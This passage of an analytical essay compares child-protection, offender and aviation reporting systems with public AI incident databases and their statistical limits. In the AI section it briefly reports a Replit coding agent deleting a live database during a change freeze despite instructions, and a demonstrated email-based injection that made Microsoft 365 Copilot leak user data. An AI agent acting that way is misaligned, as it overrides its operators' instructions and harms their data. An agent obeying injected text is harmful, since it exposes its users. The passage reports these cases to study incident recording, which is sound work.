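The inspectors found that police and probation generally communicated well even though ViSOR was underused, and thought that joint management at Levels 2 and 3 largely achieved its aims. In North Wales, the two services had begun daily online meetings about new intelligence, and kept them after the pandemic because they were so useful. Level 1 was the weak point, and official guidance had made it weaker by not requiring a ViSOR record for Level 1 offenders in Category 2, who are mostly people imprisoned for violence. HMPPS (2022), the prison and probation service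 for England and Wales, changed this rule in December 2022. However, vetting and training remained a bottleneck, because each area would start creating the extra records only once enough of its staff had completed both.

The government began work on a replacement, the Multi-Agency Public Protection System (MAPPS), in 2020, according to a minister in the Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Prisoners Bill*. In 2022 the inspectors expected it at the end of 2023. The Scottish Government's *Multi-Agency Public Protection Arrangements (MAPPA) in Scotland*, which covers the year to March 2025, reports successful connection tests, but users had not yet previewed the system and the data had not yet been transferred. Police guidance from the College of Policing, *Managing sexual offenders and violent offenders* (2017), still named ViSOR as the shared database after an update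 in March 2026. MAPPS should be easier to use and draw more information from other systems, but it will start with ViSOR's data, so an address that nobody entered in 2022 will be missing from the new system too.

### How the Dutch index makes a match

The Verwijsindex Risicojongeren (VIR), or reference index for young people at risk, is a pointer index. Unusually, professionals learn who else is involved with a child only after they have flagged the child.

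Suppose a school attendance officer is worried about a boy who has stopped coming to class. She enters his details, but no account of his problems, in her local system, which is linked to the national index. If nobody else has flagged him, nothing happens. If a youth worker in another town flags him later, the index notifies both of them of the match. With the consent of the boy or his parents, they can then ring each other to discuss the case. The index can also match professionals who have flagged different children in the same family, and it is supposed to keep working when a family moves.

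This is more private than ContactPoint, where an authorised user could open a child's record by giving a reason. The law also sets a fairly high bar for flagging. The professional must be convinced that a risk stands in the way of the young person's development into adulthood, according to a government answer to the lower house of the Dutch parliament. If someone objects successfully, the operator must delete the entry, including from the archive of past reports.

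Professionals need judgement to apply that test. A 2009 guide from Verwijsindex.nl, the index's own website, gives the example of a pupil who is missing school but has adequate marks and involved parents, and whose family is on a skiing holiday. It advises weighing such facts before flagging anyone. This is sensible, but two careful people can weigh the same facts differently, and the index works only if both decide to flag the child.

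### The arithmetic of partial participation

If each of two professionals flags a child with probability 0.3, and they decide independently, both will flag the child only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). A list that recorded a child after a single flag would include 51% of such children. The Dutch rule, which requires both flags, loses most of that coverage in order to protect privacy.

The next table shows the chance of a match, meaning that at least two professionals flag the same child, when two or four are involved.

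| Chance that each professional flags the child | Match with two professionals | Match with four professionals |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 5% |
| 30% | 9% | 35% |
| 50% | 25% | 69% |
| 70% | 49% | 92% |
| 90% | 81% | Over 99% |

Among children who see two professionals, the index misses half even at 70% participation. It misses far fewer when four professionals are involved, but a family seeing four is also more likely to have told one of them about the others.

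The 9% figure assumes that the two professionals flag children independently, which is a simplification. If both notice the same obvious danger signs, they will flag the same children more often, and the match rate could rise as high as 30%. It could also fall below 9% if each assumes that the other has already flagged the child.

Low participation also discourages the people who do take part. At 30% participation, seven out of ten flags in the two-person case produce no response. If flagging a child takes 15 minutes and a match saves 45 minutes of phone calls, a professional who expects a 30% chance of a match spends 15 minutes to save an average of 13.5. At a 40% chance, she would save 18. These numbers are invented, and many professionals would flag a child for the child's sake even if it took more time than it saved. But the example shows how the same software can be worth using in one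 town and a waste of time in the next, even if the staff differ only in what they expect of each other.

Uneven use is particularly harmful when families move between regions. If professionals flag 60% of cases in one region and 10% in another, two professionals in the first region will match 36% of the time, but one professional in each region will match only 6% of the time. If professionals in both regions flagged 35% of cases, the cross-border figure would be 12%. The first region cannot fix this alone, because even if its staff flagged every child, the cross-border figure would only reach 10%.

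### What the Dutch evaluations found

Researchers evaluated the index repeatedly between 2012 and 2021, and the government drew much the same conclusion from their work whenever the subject came up. In an April 2021 letter to the Tweede Kamer, a minister welcomed a rise in matches and family matches, but said that use varied so much between areas that the index still lacked national coverage. The rise is weaker evidence of success than it sounds. When a match needs two flags, increasing participation from 10% to 15% more than doubles the number of matches, but still leaves almost 98% of two-professional cases unmatched.

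ZonMw's second statutory evaluation, *Tweede evaluatie Wet verwijsindex risicojongeren*, came out in 2020. Maarten van Ooijen, the state secretary for health, later told parliament that further research that year had found the index more useful to professionals for coordinating early and adjusting their plans in areas that worked to make it function. The arithmetic predicts this result, but the result doesn't prove that local effort caused the difference, because areas where agencies already cooperated well may also have been the ones willing to invest in the index.

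*De VIR in beeld*, a 2021 study by DSP-groep, surveyed professionals who had had a match and separately questioned municipalities that did not use the index. The professionals could say whether a match helped, but they were less able to describe the experience of a colleague who had flagged a dozen children, heard nothing and stopped flagging.

ViSOR's intended users could not get access to it, whereas many Dutch professionals could flag a child in the index but chose not to. The law required municipalities to provide the index but only permitted the people who knew the children to flag them. A youth worker who flags a teenager risks losing his trust, and he may stop talking to her if he learns that he is in an index of young people "at risk". The match she hopes to get in return may never come. Representatives of young people and parents had raised concerns about how well informed young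 people were. Van Ooijen knew of no extensive research into how young people experienced the index, so it is hard to say how often flagging damaged trust.

Pressing staff to flag more children was also risky. The government had recently received signs that some professionals were flagging children unlawfully, and the association of municipalities (VNG) had to remind its members of the legal requirements. The index therefore had too few entries, and some of them should not have been there.

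### The argument over abolition

In December 2021 the Dutch parliament asked the government to remove the index from the Youth Act as a legal duty, and to protect young people's privacy in law if some regions wanted to keep using it. The government agreed to remove the duty but not to add the legal protection. Its reasons appear in *Vragen van het lid Van der Plas (BBB)* (Van der Plas and Van Ooijen, 2024), a written exchange from April 2024 in which an opponent of abolition questioned the state secretary.

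Van Ooijen argued that the state may store personal data about children only if doing so is proportionate, and that an index that doesn't work can't be proportionate. The main justification for the index was that it connected professionals across regions. Once some regions dropped out, it would do this even less well, and the state would lose its legal ground for keeping the data. Poor use thus became a reason to stop collecting the data in the Netherlands, whereas for ViSOR it had been a reason to train more staff.

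Caroline van der Plas, defending the index, replied in effect that the government was abolishing something useful without replacing it. She warned that professionals would miss signals that cross regions or services, and that cases would drag on and escalate. Van Ooijen pointed to closer local teamwork and to the compulsory reporting code for domestic violence and child abuse, under which a specialist agency, Veilig Thuis, can combine reports from different regions. The code covers children in danger at home, but it is less obviously a substitute for the index in other cases, such as a truant whose attendance officer and debt counsellor don't know about each other.

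The municipality of Gennep wanted to repair the index instead. Its motion, described in VNG's *Samenvatting en preadvies motie Gennep* (2024), asked the association to press the government to reconsider, and to explore turning the index into a system for working together in which parents and young people would have a say. This might increase trust, but enough professionals would still need to take part.

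Van Ooijen's refusal to let willing regions continue is the most debatable part of his case. According to the 2009 guide, most matches arise within a local partnership, and the later research found the index most useful where local bodies supported it. A region with high participation could argue that its own index was proportionate even if the national one was not. He did allow regions to propose an alternative if it fitted the law and the government's wider youth care reforms.

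The law still required the index when he wrote. A government bill, the *Wet vervallen VIR, woonplaatsbeginsel en kwaliteit*, would remove it from the Youth Act, but municipalities remain bound by the requirement until such a change takes effect.

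## Hospital alerts and confidential aviation reports: narrower systems that lasted

England's hospital alert service for vulnerable children has run since 2014, and the US system for confidential pilot reports since 1976. Each does one fairly small job, and the people who supply the information get something back quickly, unlike probation officers using ViSOR and most Dutch youth workers.

### A child arrives at accident and emergency

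The Child Protection Information Sharing service (CP-IS) covers children in England who are in council care or have a child protection plan. Suppose a girl from Leeds with a protection plan hurts her wrist while staying with an uncle in Bristol. When hospital staff open her record, their software finds her in CP-IS by her NHS number, which identifies each patient, and alerts them that she has a plan.

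The NHS's official service description, *Child Protection*, says hospital staff using Child Protection – Information Sharing (CP-IS) can see the type of plan a child is on, its start and end dates, and the responsible council's daytime and emergency phone numbers. CP-IS automatically notifies that council's social work team when the child attends urgent care. Hospital staff and social workers can both see up to 25 earlier urgent care visits anywhere in England, so a social worker might spot three injuries treated at three different hospitals.

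Neither side sees the other's notes through CP-IS. Each knows whom to ring, but they still have to talk before the doctor learns why the council drew up the plan or the social worker learns what was wrong with the wrist.

Hospital staff see CP-IS alerts in software they already use, which matters because health staff had told Munro that people would rarely check a separate system. Social workers upload the details from their own case management software, so they avoid most of the double entry that probation officers resented in ViSOR.

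Connecting even this short list took years. By March 2019 CP-IS had reached 93% of both councils and urgent care sites, which together used more than 70 computer systems, according to NHS Digital's *Child safeguarding system reaches 100 per cent roll-out in London*. Councils had uploaded records of more than 179,000 children, equivalent to about 1.6% of the 11 million in ContactPoint. All councils now take part, although no rule formally requires them to, and the service is available at over 1,200 urgent care sites.

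These figures measure connections, not how often a nurse read an alert, rang the council and did something different as a result. The NHS credits CP-IS with earlier intervention and safer care, citing case studies, which can show that an alert helped a particular child but not how often that happens. CP-IS has clearly solved the problem of access, but its effect on children is much less certain.

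It also has gaps. Munro's objection to a narrow index also applies here, because most of the worst cases she cited had never involved a protection plan. The flag stays visible for a year after a plan or a period in care ends, according to the NHS. An unborn baby's plan is held on the mother's record, but it uploads only if the council has recorded her NHS number and linked the two. Technical support is available from 8am to 6pm on weekdays, so a fault on a Friday night could last until Monday, even though emergency departments are open all weekend.

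The NHS has been extending CP-IS from urgent care to planned care, including GPs, school nurses, mental health services and abortion clinics. This adds many users and some very sensitive settings. CP-IS doesn't notify social workers about planned visits, so if a girl in care goes to an abortion clinic, the clinic can see that she is in care, but CP-IS doesn't alert her council. This limit is sensible, but officials may come under pressure to remove it after a bad case.

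### Why pilots distrusted the regulator

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a Virginia mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their landing clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it to their company, which warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning on to TWA's pilots.

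The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a national reporting programme in 1975. It promised pilots some protection, but reports of their mistakes would go to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA came to accept that its enforcement role would discourage people from "trusting and using the new program", according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the US pilots' association AOPA. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had aviation expertise and no power over pilots, to receive the reports instead. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976.

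### What a pilot gives and what she gets

Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs 500 feet above her assigned altitude. She sends NASA a report, with her name and phone number on a separate strip. Analysts with aviation experience read it and may call her to clarify something. They then remove her name and other identifying details and return the strip to her as a dated receipt, after which NASA cannot tell anyone who wrote the report.

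The FAA may still learn of the mistake from radar. It can investigate and record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets the conditions in its Advisory Circular 00-46F. She must have reported the violation within ten days of committing it or learning of it, she must not have broken the rules deliberately, and the FAA must not have found her in violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence or qualifications. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with names included.

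This does let careless pilots escape punishment for some honest mistakes, though the five-year condition makes it a poor strategy for anyone who is often careless. In exchange, the FAA learns about errors that no radar would have caught. The pilot also benefits immediately from reporting, unlike a social worker filling in an Integrated Children's System form.

Analysts code the reports they select for the database so that researchers can search them. If a report describes a continuing hazard, such as a confusing sign beside a runway, NASA can alert the airport or the FAA. NASA also publishes a newsletter, *CALLBACK*, so that pilots can learn from one another's mistakes and see what became of their reports. NASA cannot order anyone to fix the sign, and its *ASRS Database Online* describes the system's mission as passing information to authorities who can investigate and decide whether to act.

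The arrangement has since spread: NASA runs a similar system for US railways, and researchers have proposed one for AI.

### Counting reports is not measuring danger

ASRS has received over 2.3 million reports in roughly fifty years, an average of fewer than 4,000 a month. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. The increase is due to more flights, easier filing and wider awareness of the protection, rather than a matching increase in the danger of flying.

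Reporters choose whether to file, and their incentives affect which events get reported. A pilot who climbed too high has a strong reason to file because she knows a controller probably noticed, while one who briefly fell asleep with nobody watching has less to gain. Altitude errors could therefore outnumber fatigue lapses in the database even if fatigue were the bigger problem. NASA does not verify the reports, and two people may describe the same event. Analysts can use ASRS to discover that something goes wrong and how, but not to calculate an accident rate.

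It is also hard to say how many accidents ASRS has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. Its survival and volume of reports are good evidence that pilots trust it, which is a smaller achievement than preventing accidents.

The NHS collected far more reports than ASRS and had more trouble learning from them. England's National Reporting and Learning System, which opened in 2003, was receiving about two million reports of patient-safety incidents a year before the NHS replaced it. At ten minutes per report, reading them all would take about 200 people working full time, while a dozen could read everything that ASRS receives. Carl Macrae, a safety researcher, argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that health services had copied aviation's enthusiasm for collecting reports but not enough of the investigation and action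 that made the reports useful. Many NHS reports described familiar events, such as falls, and a hospital would learn little from another thousand of them.

### England tries again

The *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* addresses the problem ContactPoint was meant to solve, that professionals don't know what others know about a child. It created a duty to share information and gave ministers the power to introduce a single identifying number for each child.

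The duty took effect on 30 September 2026. It covers councils, the NHS, police, probation, schools and nurseries, among others. Suppose a teacher notices that a boy is often absent on Mondays and knows that a social worker is assessing his family. If she considers the absences relevant to his safety or welfare and thinks they may help the social worker, the school must share them, unless sharing them would harm the boy more than withholding them.

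Government guidance describes asking for consent as a "false choice", according to Safeguarding Network's *New Information Sharing Duty* (2026), a briefing for schools. Organisations will ordinarily rely on their legal duties instead, though they should be open with families about what they share. The reason, according to the Department for Education's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill 2024 policy summary notes*, is that protecting children takes priority over any need for consent.

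The duty should help a teacher who has relevant information but worries about breaking confidentiality, since the Act removes that obstacle. It will help less if the teacher doesn't realise that the absences matter. Safeguarding Network expects schools to share attendance, behaviour and wellbeing concerns earlier, including some that look minor on their own. Minor concerns can add up, but a social worker has to find time to read them. Families may also tell a school less if they expect it to pass everything on.

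Ministers have declined to add a national recording system for schools. A coroner asked for a standard safeguarding tool after a 16-year-old girl died (Lucas, 2026, *Coroner's call for standard safeguarding tool rejected*). He found that some staff at her school were not proficient with its safeguarding software and that important information went unrecorded, although he did not think the school had caused her death. The government replied that a national tool was not the solution and pointed to the new Act. A common tool might make training easier, but the Integrated Children's System showed that a national form can also make records worse.

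### A number instead of a database

The government has not yet chosen the identifier, but it will probably be the NHS number. Officials began testing it with Wigan council in April 2025. *DfE to test integrating NHS numbers into school systems* (Lucas, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the department was preparing to test it in the software that schools use for pupil records. Ministers intend to make the necessary regulations by the end of this Parliament in 2029.

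A central database holds information in one place, where authorised users can search it. With a shared identifier, each organisation keeps its own records and only adds a common label to them. If a school and a clinic both store a girl's NHS number, the clinic can find the right file when the school calls, even if one has her as Katie and the other as Katherine.

| Question | ContactPoint, as planned | CP-IS | Shared identifier alone |
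|---|---|---|---|
| Do these two records belong to the same child? | Software compared names and other details | Matched by NHS number | Matched by NHS number |
| Who else is working with the child? | Most services | The responsible council | No answer |
| What do they know? | No answer; the user had to ring | Type and dates of the plan | No answer; the user has to ask |

The number first has to be matched to the right record. In the pilot design in the Department for Education's *Architecture*, a council's computer sends each child's name and date of birth, and sometimes other details, to the NHS. The search starts with strict rules and loosens them if nothing matches, for example by swapping the day and month of birth in case someone typed them in the wrong order. The software accepts a single match that scores at least 0.95 out of 1. Staff have to check lower scores, multiple matches and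 failures by hand.

ContactPoint's matching problem also arises here. A loose rule could give one twin the other's number, while a strict rule would leave more children for staff to check manually. If 2% of 11 million children needed checking, staff would have 220,000 cases to resolve. But once staff had found a child's correct number, other organisations could reuse it instead of matching by name again.

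### What the privacy experts fear

*NHS numbers are for life, not just for children*, by the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential, argues that a system for tracking children by NHS number would also track the adults they become, because the number lasts for life. The group distrusts the education department's handling of pupil data, on which the number's security would partly depend. Earlier advice from the ICO, the data protection regulator, similarly opposed the use of NHS numbers by non-health bodies for purposes unrelated to services they ran jointly with the NHS.

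According to the blogger thomaster, in *The number in the clear*, who examined the department's public code repository, officials apparently designed a more private system that would give each organisation a different code for the same child. Only a national service could have connected the codes. Officials then rejected this design in favour of the plain NHS number, which makes records easier to link. A thief with leaked files from a school and a clinic could match them instantly by that number. Separate codes would reduce this danger but not remove it, because the thief could still match many of the records by name and birth date.

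The government has responded mostly by promising to limit what the identifier is used for. Shabana Mahmood, then home secretary, told MPs in December 2025 that it was a child safety measure "and not for anything else" (Parallel Parliament). Josh MacAlister, an education minister, said in a written answer that existing data protection rules would apply and that the security the number needed would be considered during the pilots (Parallel Parliament).

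The Act partly supports Mahmood's promise. It requires organisations to attach the number only when doing so is likely to help someone directly with safeguarding or welfare work, and would not harm the child more than leaving it out. But these conditions limit only the duty to use the number, and the section does not ban using it for other purposes. Preventing those uses is left to general data protection law, which a later Parliament could change. Ministers can require police, among other bodies, to use the number, and officials have already studied how it would work in police systems, according to a Home Office statement to Parliament in June 2026. Police use is reasonable for finding a missing child, but it also makes scope creep easier.

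A social worker can't tell from a child's number alone whom to ring. The government's plan, *Better care for children*, mentions possible further digital services to help practitioners find information once the systems share an identifier. thomaster reports that the department had at one stage accepted a design for a pointer index, a central register of which organisation held which records about a child, and that developers removed the related search applications in July 2026. If ministers revive the register, they will have to decide again which children it covers and how many people may search it.

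## Public AI incident databases built from news and volunteers

The databases described so far received reports from people tied to the operator by a job, a licence or a legal duty. Public AI incident databases rely instead on journalists, volunteers and software that scans the news, so they include a harm only if somebody noticed it, connected it to an AI system and published an account.

### From news story to entry

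The AI Incident Database (AIID) began in 2018 as a spreadsheet, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a talk by its founder. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article. An editor decides whether it describes a specific event, whether an AI system helped to cause it, and whether anyone suffered harm or nearly did. If the event is already in the database, the editor attaches the report to the existing incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors that a later lawsuit or official inquiry is normally another report on the same incident. It also stresses that the database records allegations without determining whether they are true.

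One entry concerns an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, where a robot punctured a can of bear repellent. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) reproduces two of the news reports behind it. According to one, 24 workers went to hospital. According to the other, one worker was in critical condition and another 54 needed treatment. An analyst could therefore count one incident or two reports, and either 24 or 55 people affected.

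The guide accepts a near miss only if something outside the AI system prevented the harm. An event qualifies if a bank clerk stops a customer from sending money to a scammer using a cloned voice, but usually not if a robot detects its own fault and shuts down. The AIID therefore holds little evidence about built-in safeguards that worked.

The AIID held 1,460 incidents by mid-2026, up from 500 in May 2023, a milestone marked in *Editor's Story* (Atherton, Lam and colleagues, 2023). *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions, or 84%. Most of them submit articles they happen to read. The Responsible AI Collaborative, which McGregor helped to found, runs the database and asks the public for donations. McGregor's talk credits one editor by name,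 Daniel Atherton, who joined as a volunteer in 2022, according to the AI Incident Database's *L'histoire des rédacteurs*. The AIID's coverage therefore depends heavily on what a few people read and have time to process.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models for most of this work. A commercial news service groups articles about the same event. A small model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then label each article separately, and the event is given the majority label. Another model uses three of the articles to write a title and summary and identify the type of harm. It also checks whether the event is already in the monitor.

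The monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues checked. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supports it. The OECD does not independently verify the articles. The description of the monitor's method gives the number of incidents and hazards found per day as about 10 in one place and about 30 in another.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) accepts public submissions and includes controversies as well as harmful events. The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds labels to the AIID's records but no events of its own, so a minister who sees the same trend in the AIID and the MIT tracker has only one piece of evidence for it.

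The newest collection, described in *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), covers AI agents, which act through tools such as browsers and email accounts. The team, who all work at the software company Anaconda, gathered 602 candidate events from 17 kinds of source, including security advisories and court records. They merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records, each with a supporting quotation.

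| Database | Main source | Who or what writes the entry | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Submitted news reports | Human editors | 1,460 incidents |
| OECD monitor | Automated news clusters | Language models | 14,530 incidents and hazards |
| AIAAIC | News and public submissions | Human editors | Hundreds of incidents in 2025, according to Richards, Benn and Zilka's *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) |
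| MIT tracker | The AIID | Adds labels only | Same events as the AIID |
| Agent Incident Registry | Security disclosures, news, court records | Human curators | 487 records |

### The same events under different rules

In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to leave it alone. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a user's data, but no one documented harm to a customer. Both events are in the Agent Incident Registry. The other two columns apply the published rules of the AIID and the OECD.

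| Event | Agent Incident Registry | AIID rules | OECD rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit deletion | Record, with realised harm | Incident | Incident |
| Copilot flaw | Record, demonstrated only | Issue (a possible harm) | Hazard |

The registry counts two records, the AIID's rules allow one incident, and the OECD's total is one or two depending on whether the analyst includes hazards. All three approaches are reasonable, but comparing their totals requires checking the rules behind each one.

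Actual searches produce larger differences. Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases where chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| Matching entries in the AIID | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor, after cleaning | 1 | 3 | 3 times |

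Most of the 77 entries were duplicates or general articles about the problem. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so a lawsuit filed months after a death will probably appear as a new event. Human editors avoid much of this, but the AIID's entries differ greatly in how many harms they cover. Its 12 entries for 2025 included an OpenAI statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. When a language model estimated the number of harms in each entry, the AIID's total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, almost entirely because of that statement and one other broad report.

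### Matching, labels and missing causes

Software might help editors group reports by incident. Russo and colleagues used 3,805 AIID reports on 815 incidents to train and test programs that compare the meaning of a new report with existing incidents. The best program put the correct incident among its top three suggestions 98.2% of the time, compared with 58.4% for an ordinary keyword method. On a test set of 475 reports, that would leave about nine for an editor to match unaided.

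This result is impressive, but the program's task was narrower than the editors'. Every test report belonged to an incident already in the collection, so the test did not measure whether the program could detect new incidents. When the researchers trained it on reports in date order, its top-three accuracy varied between 88% and 95%. They had not tried it in the AIID's daily work, where editors still matched reports by hand.

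There is less evidence on whether people would label the same incident the same way. The AIID hosts several taxonomies, or systems of categories, because its founders expected reasonable people to disagree. One, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, classifies the harm. Another, Goals, Methods and Failures, classifies the technical cause and marks it as known or possible. MIT's scheme covers who or what caused the harm and which of 24 kinds of risk it belongs to. According to Sidhu and colleagues, no taxonomy has been applied to the whole database, although a separate research team reports using a language model to label all 1,200 incidents then in the AIID under MIT's scheme.

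Those labels can be produced quickly and still be wrong. Mengesha and colleagues compared their language model with a panel of people on two questions and found that it differed from them about as much as they differed from one another. They call this a sanity check because the sample was small. In the Agent Incident Registry, a second person reviewed all 487 records but could see the first person's labels. This helps catch mistakes, but it doesn't measure how often two people would agree if they labeled the records independently.

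News reports rarely contain the technical cause of a failure. In the Replit case, the agent may have misread its instructions, or the surrounding software may have failed to pass them on. Its permissions may also have been too broad. These explanations call for different repairs, and an investigator would need the agent's logs and settings to tell which ones apply. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that databases based on voluntary, public information usually lack such material, including the agent's written reasoning. Companies have it but seldom publish it, partly because it can contain users' private data.

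### What newspapers leave out

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone must detect the harm, attribute it to AI, make a record and disclose it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition. The losses multiply, as they do across the steps in child protection, so any gap between two kinds of harm widens. Suppose a shocking chatbot reply to an American teenager has an 80% chance of passing each filter, and a credit-scoring program that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English has a 30% chance. About 26% of the first kind of harm would reach the database, but only 0.07% of the second, a ratio of 360 to one. These percentages are invented, but Atherton and McGregor do expect their database to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and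 English-language reporting.

The AIID's count of self-driving incidents can be checked directly against official reports, because California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report collisions. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two monthly series. The correlation was only 0.12, where 1 would mean the two moved together perfectly. Allowing for delays of up to six months raised it to no more than 0.20.

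They also sorted each month into one of six phases adapted from epidemics, such as "rapid expansion". The two sources agreed on the phase in 15.3% of 85 months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. (The stated dates, January 2019 to February 2025, cover only 74 months.) Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062.

The test was somewhat harsh because the AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, while California had at least one collision every month, so the two sources could not agree in those 46. In the other 39 months, they agreed about 13 times, when roughly eight agreements would be expected by chance. The AIID also did not aim to collect every minor collision. The comparison is good evidence against using AIID counts to track safety from month to month, but it doesn't suggest that individual entries are false.

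Abraham and colleagues concluded that experts should judge the phase, using the database as one source. They showed that someone reading the AIID's entries could pick out important changes, such as Waymo's arrival in California and Cruise's later withdrawal. But Abraham and colleagues already knew the history and had seen the official data. A fairer test would give the entries to experts who didn't know the history and hadn't seen that data.

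Source bias also affects the Agent Incident Registry, even though it draws on much more than news. Harm was realised in 179 of its 202 records of attacks and accidents in real use, but in only five of its 285 disclosures and demonstrations by researchers. The overall share of records with realised harm, 38%, therefore mostly reflects how many researchers' findings the curators included. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, the share was 24%, but it rises to 31% if the records from a single website are excluded. Kumar and colleagues sensibly warn against treating any of these figures as a failure rate.

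### Twice the incidents, four times the use

Even a database free of duplicates would need a measure of exposure before anyone could use it to judge whether AI was becoming safer. The number of recorded incidents is the product of three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms recorded

If recorded incidents double while use quadruples, harms per use have halved, provided the share of harms that gets recorded stays the same. But that share depends on editors and reporters, whose interest changes. In every row below, use has quadrupled and recorded incidents have doubled.

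| Share of harms recorded | Harms per use |
|---|---|
| Doubles | Fall to a quarter |
| Stays the same | Fall by half |
| Halves | Stay the same |
| Falls to a quarter | Double |

The headline "AI incidents double" could appear whether the technology has become four times safer or twice as dangerous, because the count also depends on how much people use it. Even if use and safety stayed the same, the count would double if a newspaper campaign doubled the share of incidents recorded.

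The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* avoids part of this problem by measuring how coverage divides among 14 themes. This is a reasonable way to study media attention, but a theme's share can fall while the harm grows, because journalists have moved on to newer topics.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate the missing exposure figure for their self-harm question. They combined OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent with estimates of American chatbot use and OpenAI's own grades for how well its models responded. They assumed that other companies' chatbots were similar. On these assumptions, relevant conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Bad responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, although the share of conversations with a bad response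 fell from 60% to 33%.

This estimate is much more informative than a count of 12 news entries, but it is fragile. OpenAI graded its own products on conversations chosen because they were challenging, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary conversations. Nobody knows whether smaller companies' chatbots improved as much. When the researchers simulated the uncertainty, the rate fell while use grew in 59% of runs and rose in 10%. They could not classify the trend in the rest.

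Abraham and colleagues had mileage data for self-driving cars. AIID incidents stayed roughly flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. They attribute the number of incidents to growing deployment, not worsening safety. That may be right, but the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), and newspapers may have covered more or fewer incidents as robotaxis became familiar. They had no such measure for deepfakes, so they used the popularity of eight projects, for face-swapping and similar tasks, on the code-sharing site GitHub. That reflects programmers' interest better than the number of fake videos in circulation.

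### Reading, citing and deciding

The AIID's intended users include product managers, risk officers and engineers. A team planning a warehouse robot could search it for past accidents and add a test for punctured aerosol cans. The team needs one relevant, accurate story rather than a representative sample, so this is the use the database suits best.

Some uses of this kind are documented. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023) describes a class in which students read ten incident summaries, chose one, and worked out who was responsible, who might have been harmed and what happened afterwards. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for AI agents. Every test involves an attacker, but the registry has 92 failures without one, including cases like Replit's. A test designer could immediately use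 those failures to write tests that involve no attacker.

Evidence that the databases have changed government decisions is weaker. The OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* describes its monitor as widely used by policymakers and researchers, which is a claim about readership rather than decisions. In Mengesha and colleagues' survey of 44 AI risk professionals, 80% said they would apply the proposed monitoring method. They were predicting their own behaviour, as were the practitioners who expected to use ContactPoint.

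Coverage of deepfake fraud shows how citations of a database can claim more than the evidence supports. In early 2026 an AIID blog post called such fraud "a default business model". Four days later The Guardian reported that it was taking place on an industrial scale, using the words "study finds". Abraham and colleagues, who include McGregor, use this episode to warn that database staff must word such statements carefully. Two months later McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, listed the Guardian's coverage among the AIID's achievements and called the database "the world's standard measure of AI harms". His own editorial guide rightly says the database is weakest when people treat it as a complete statistical census.

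### The case for an imperfect record

McGregor's better argument is that somebody had to start collecting incidents. Aviation had decades of shared accident records, while AI companies were repeating one another's mistakes with no shared record of them. The laws that now require some AI incident reports cover few events and mostly keep the reports from the public. Without the volunteers, researchers studying wrongful arrests or deaths linked to chatbots would have to start by searching the web for cases.

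The AIID's editors have also had to settle questions that official forms can leave open, because they handle thousands of untidy submissions. Two years after the launch, they had a backlog of reports that didn't meet their criteria. In response, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) separated actual events from possible harms and from repeats of known failures. The current guide also ranks six ways of dating an incident. McGregor says the AIID's work helped lay the foundations of the OECD's common reporting framework, which in turn prompted work on international standards. He has an interest in saying so, but the influence on definitions is plausible, and it is valuable even if the AIID's incident counts are poor.

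There is less evidence that publicity pushes companies to improve or to share what they know. McGregor concedes that, after eight years, companies and governments have not contributed their own records as he had hoped. He blames product liability. An engineer's honest account of how a chatbot harmed someone could help other companies avoid the same failure, but it could also help the victim's lawyers, so companies have good reason not to write it. The AIID can't offer them anything like the protection that American pilots get for reporting to NASA.

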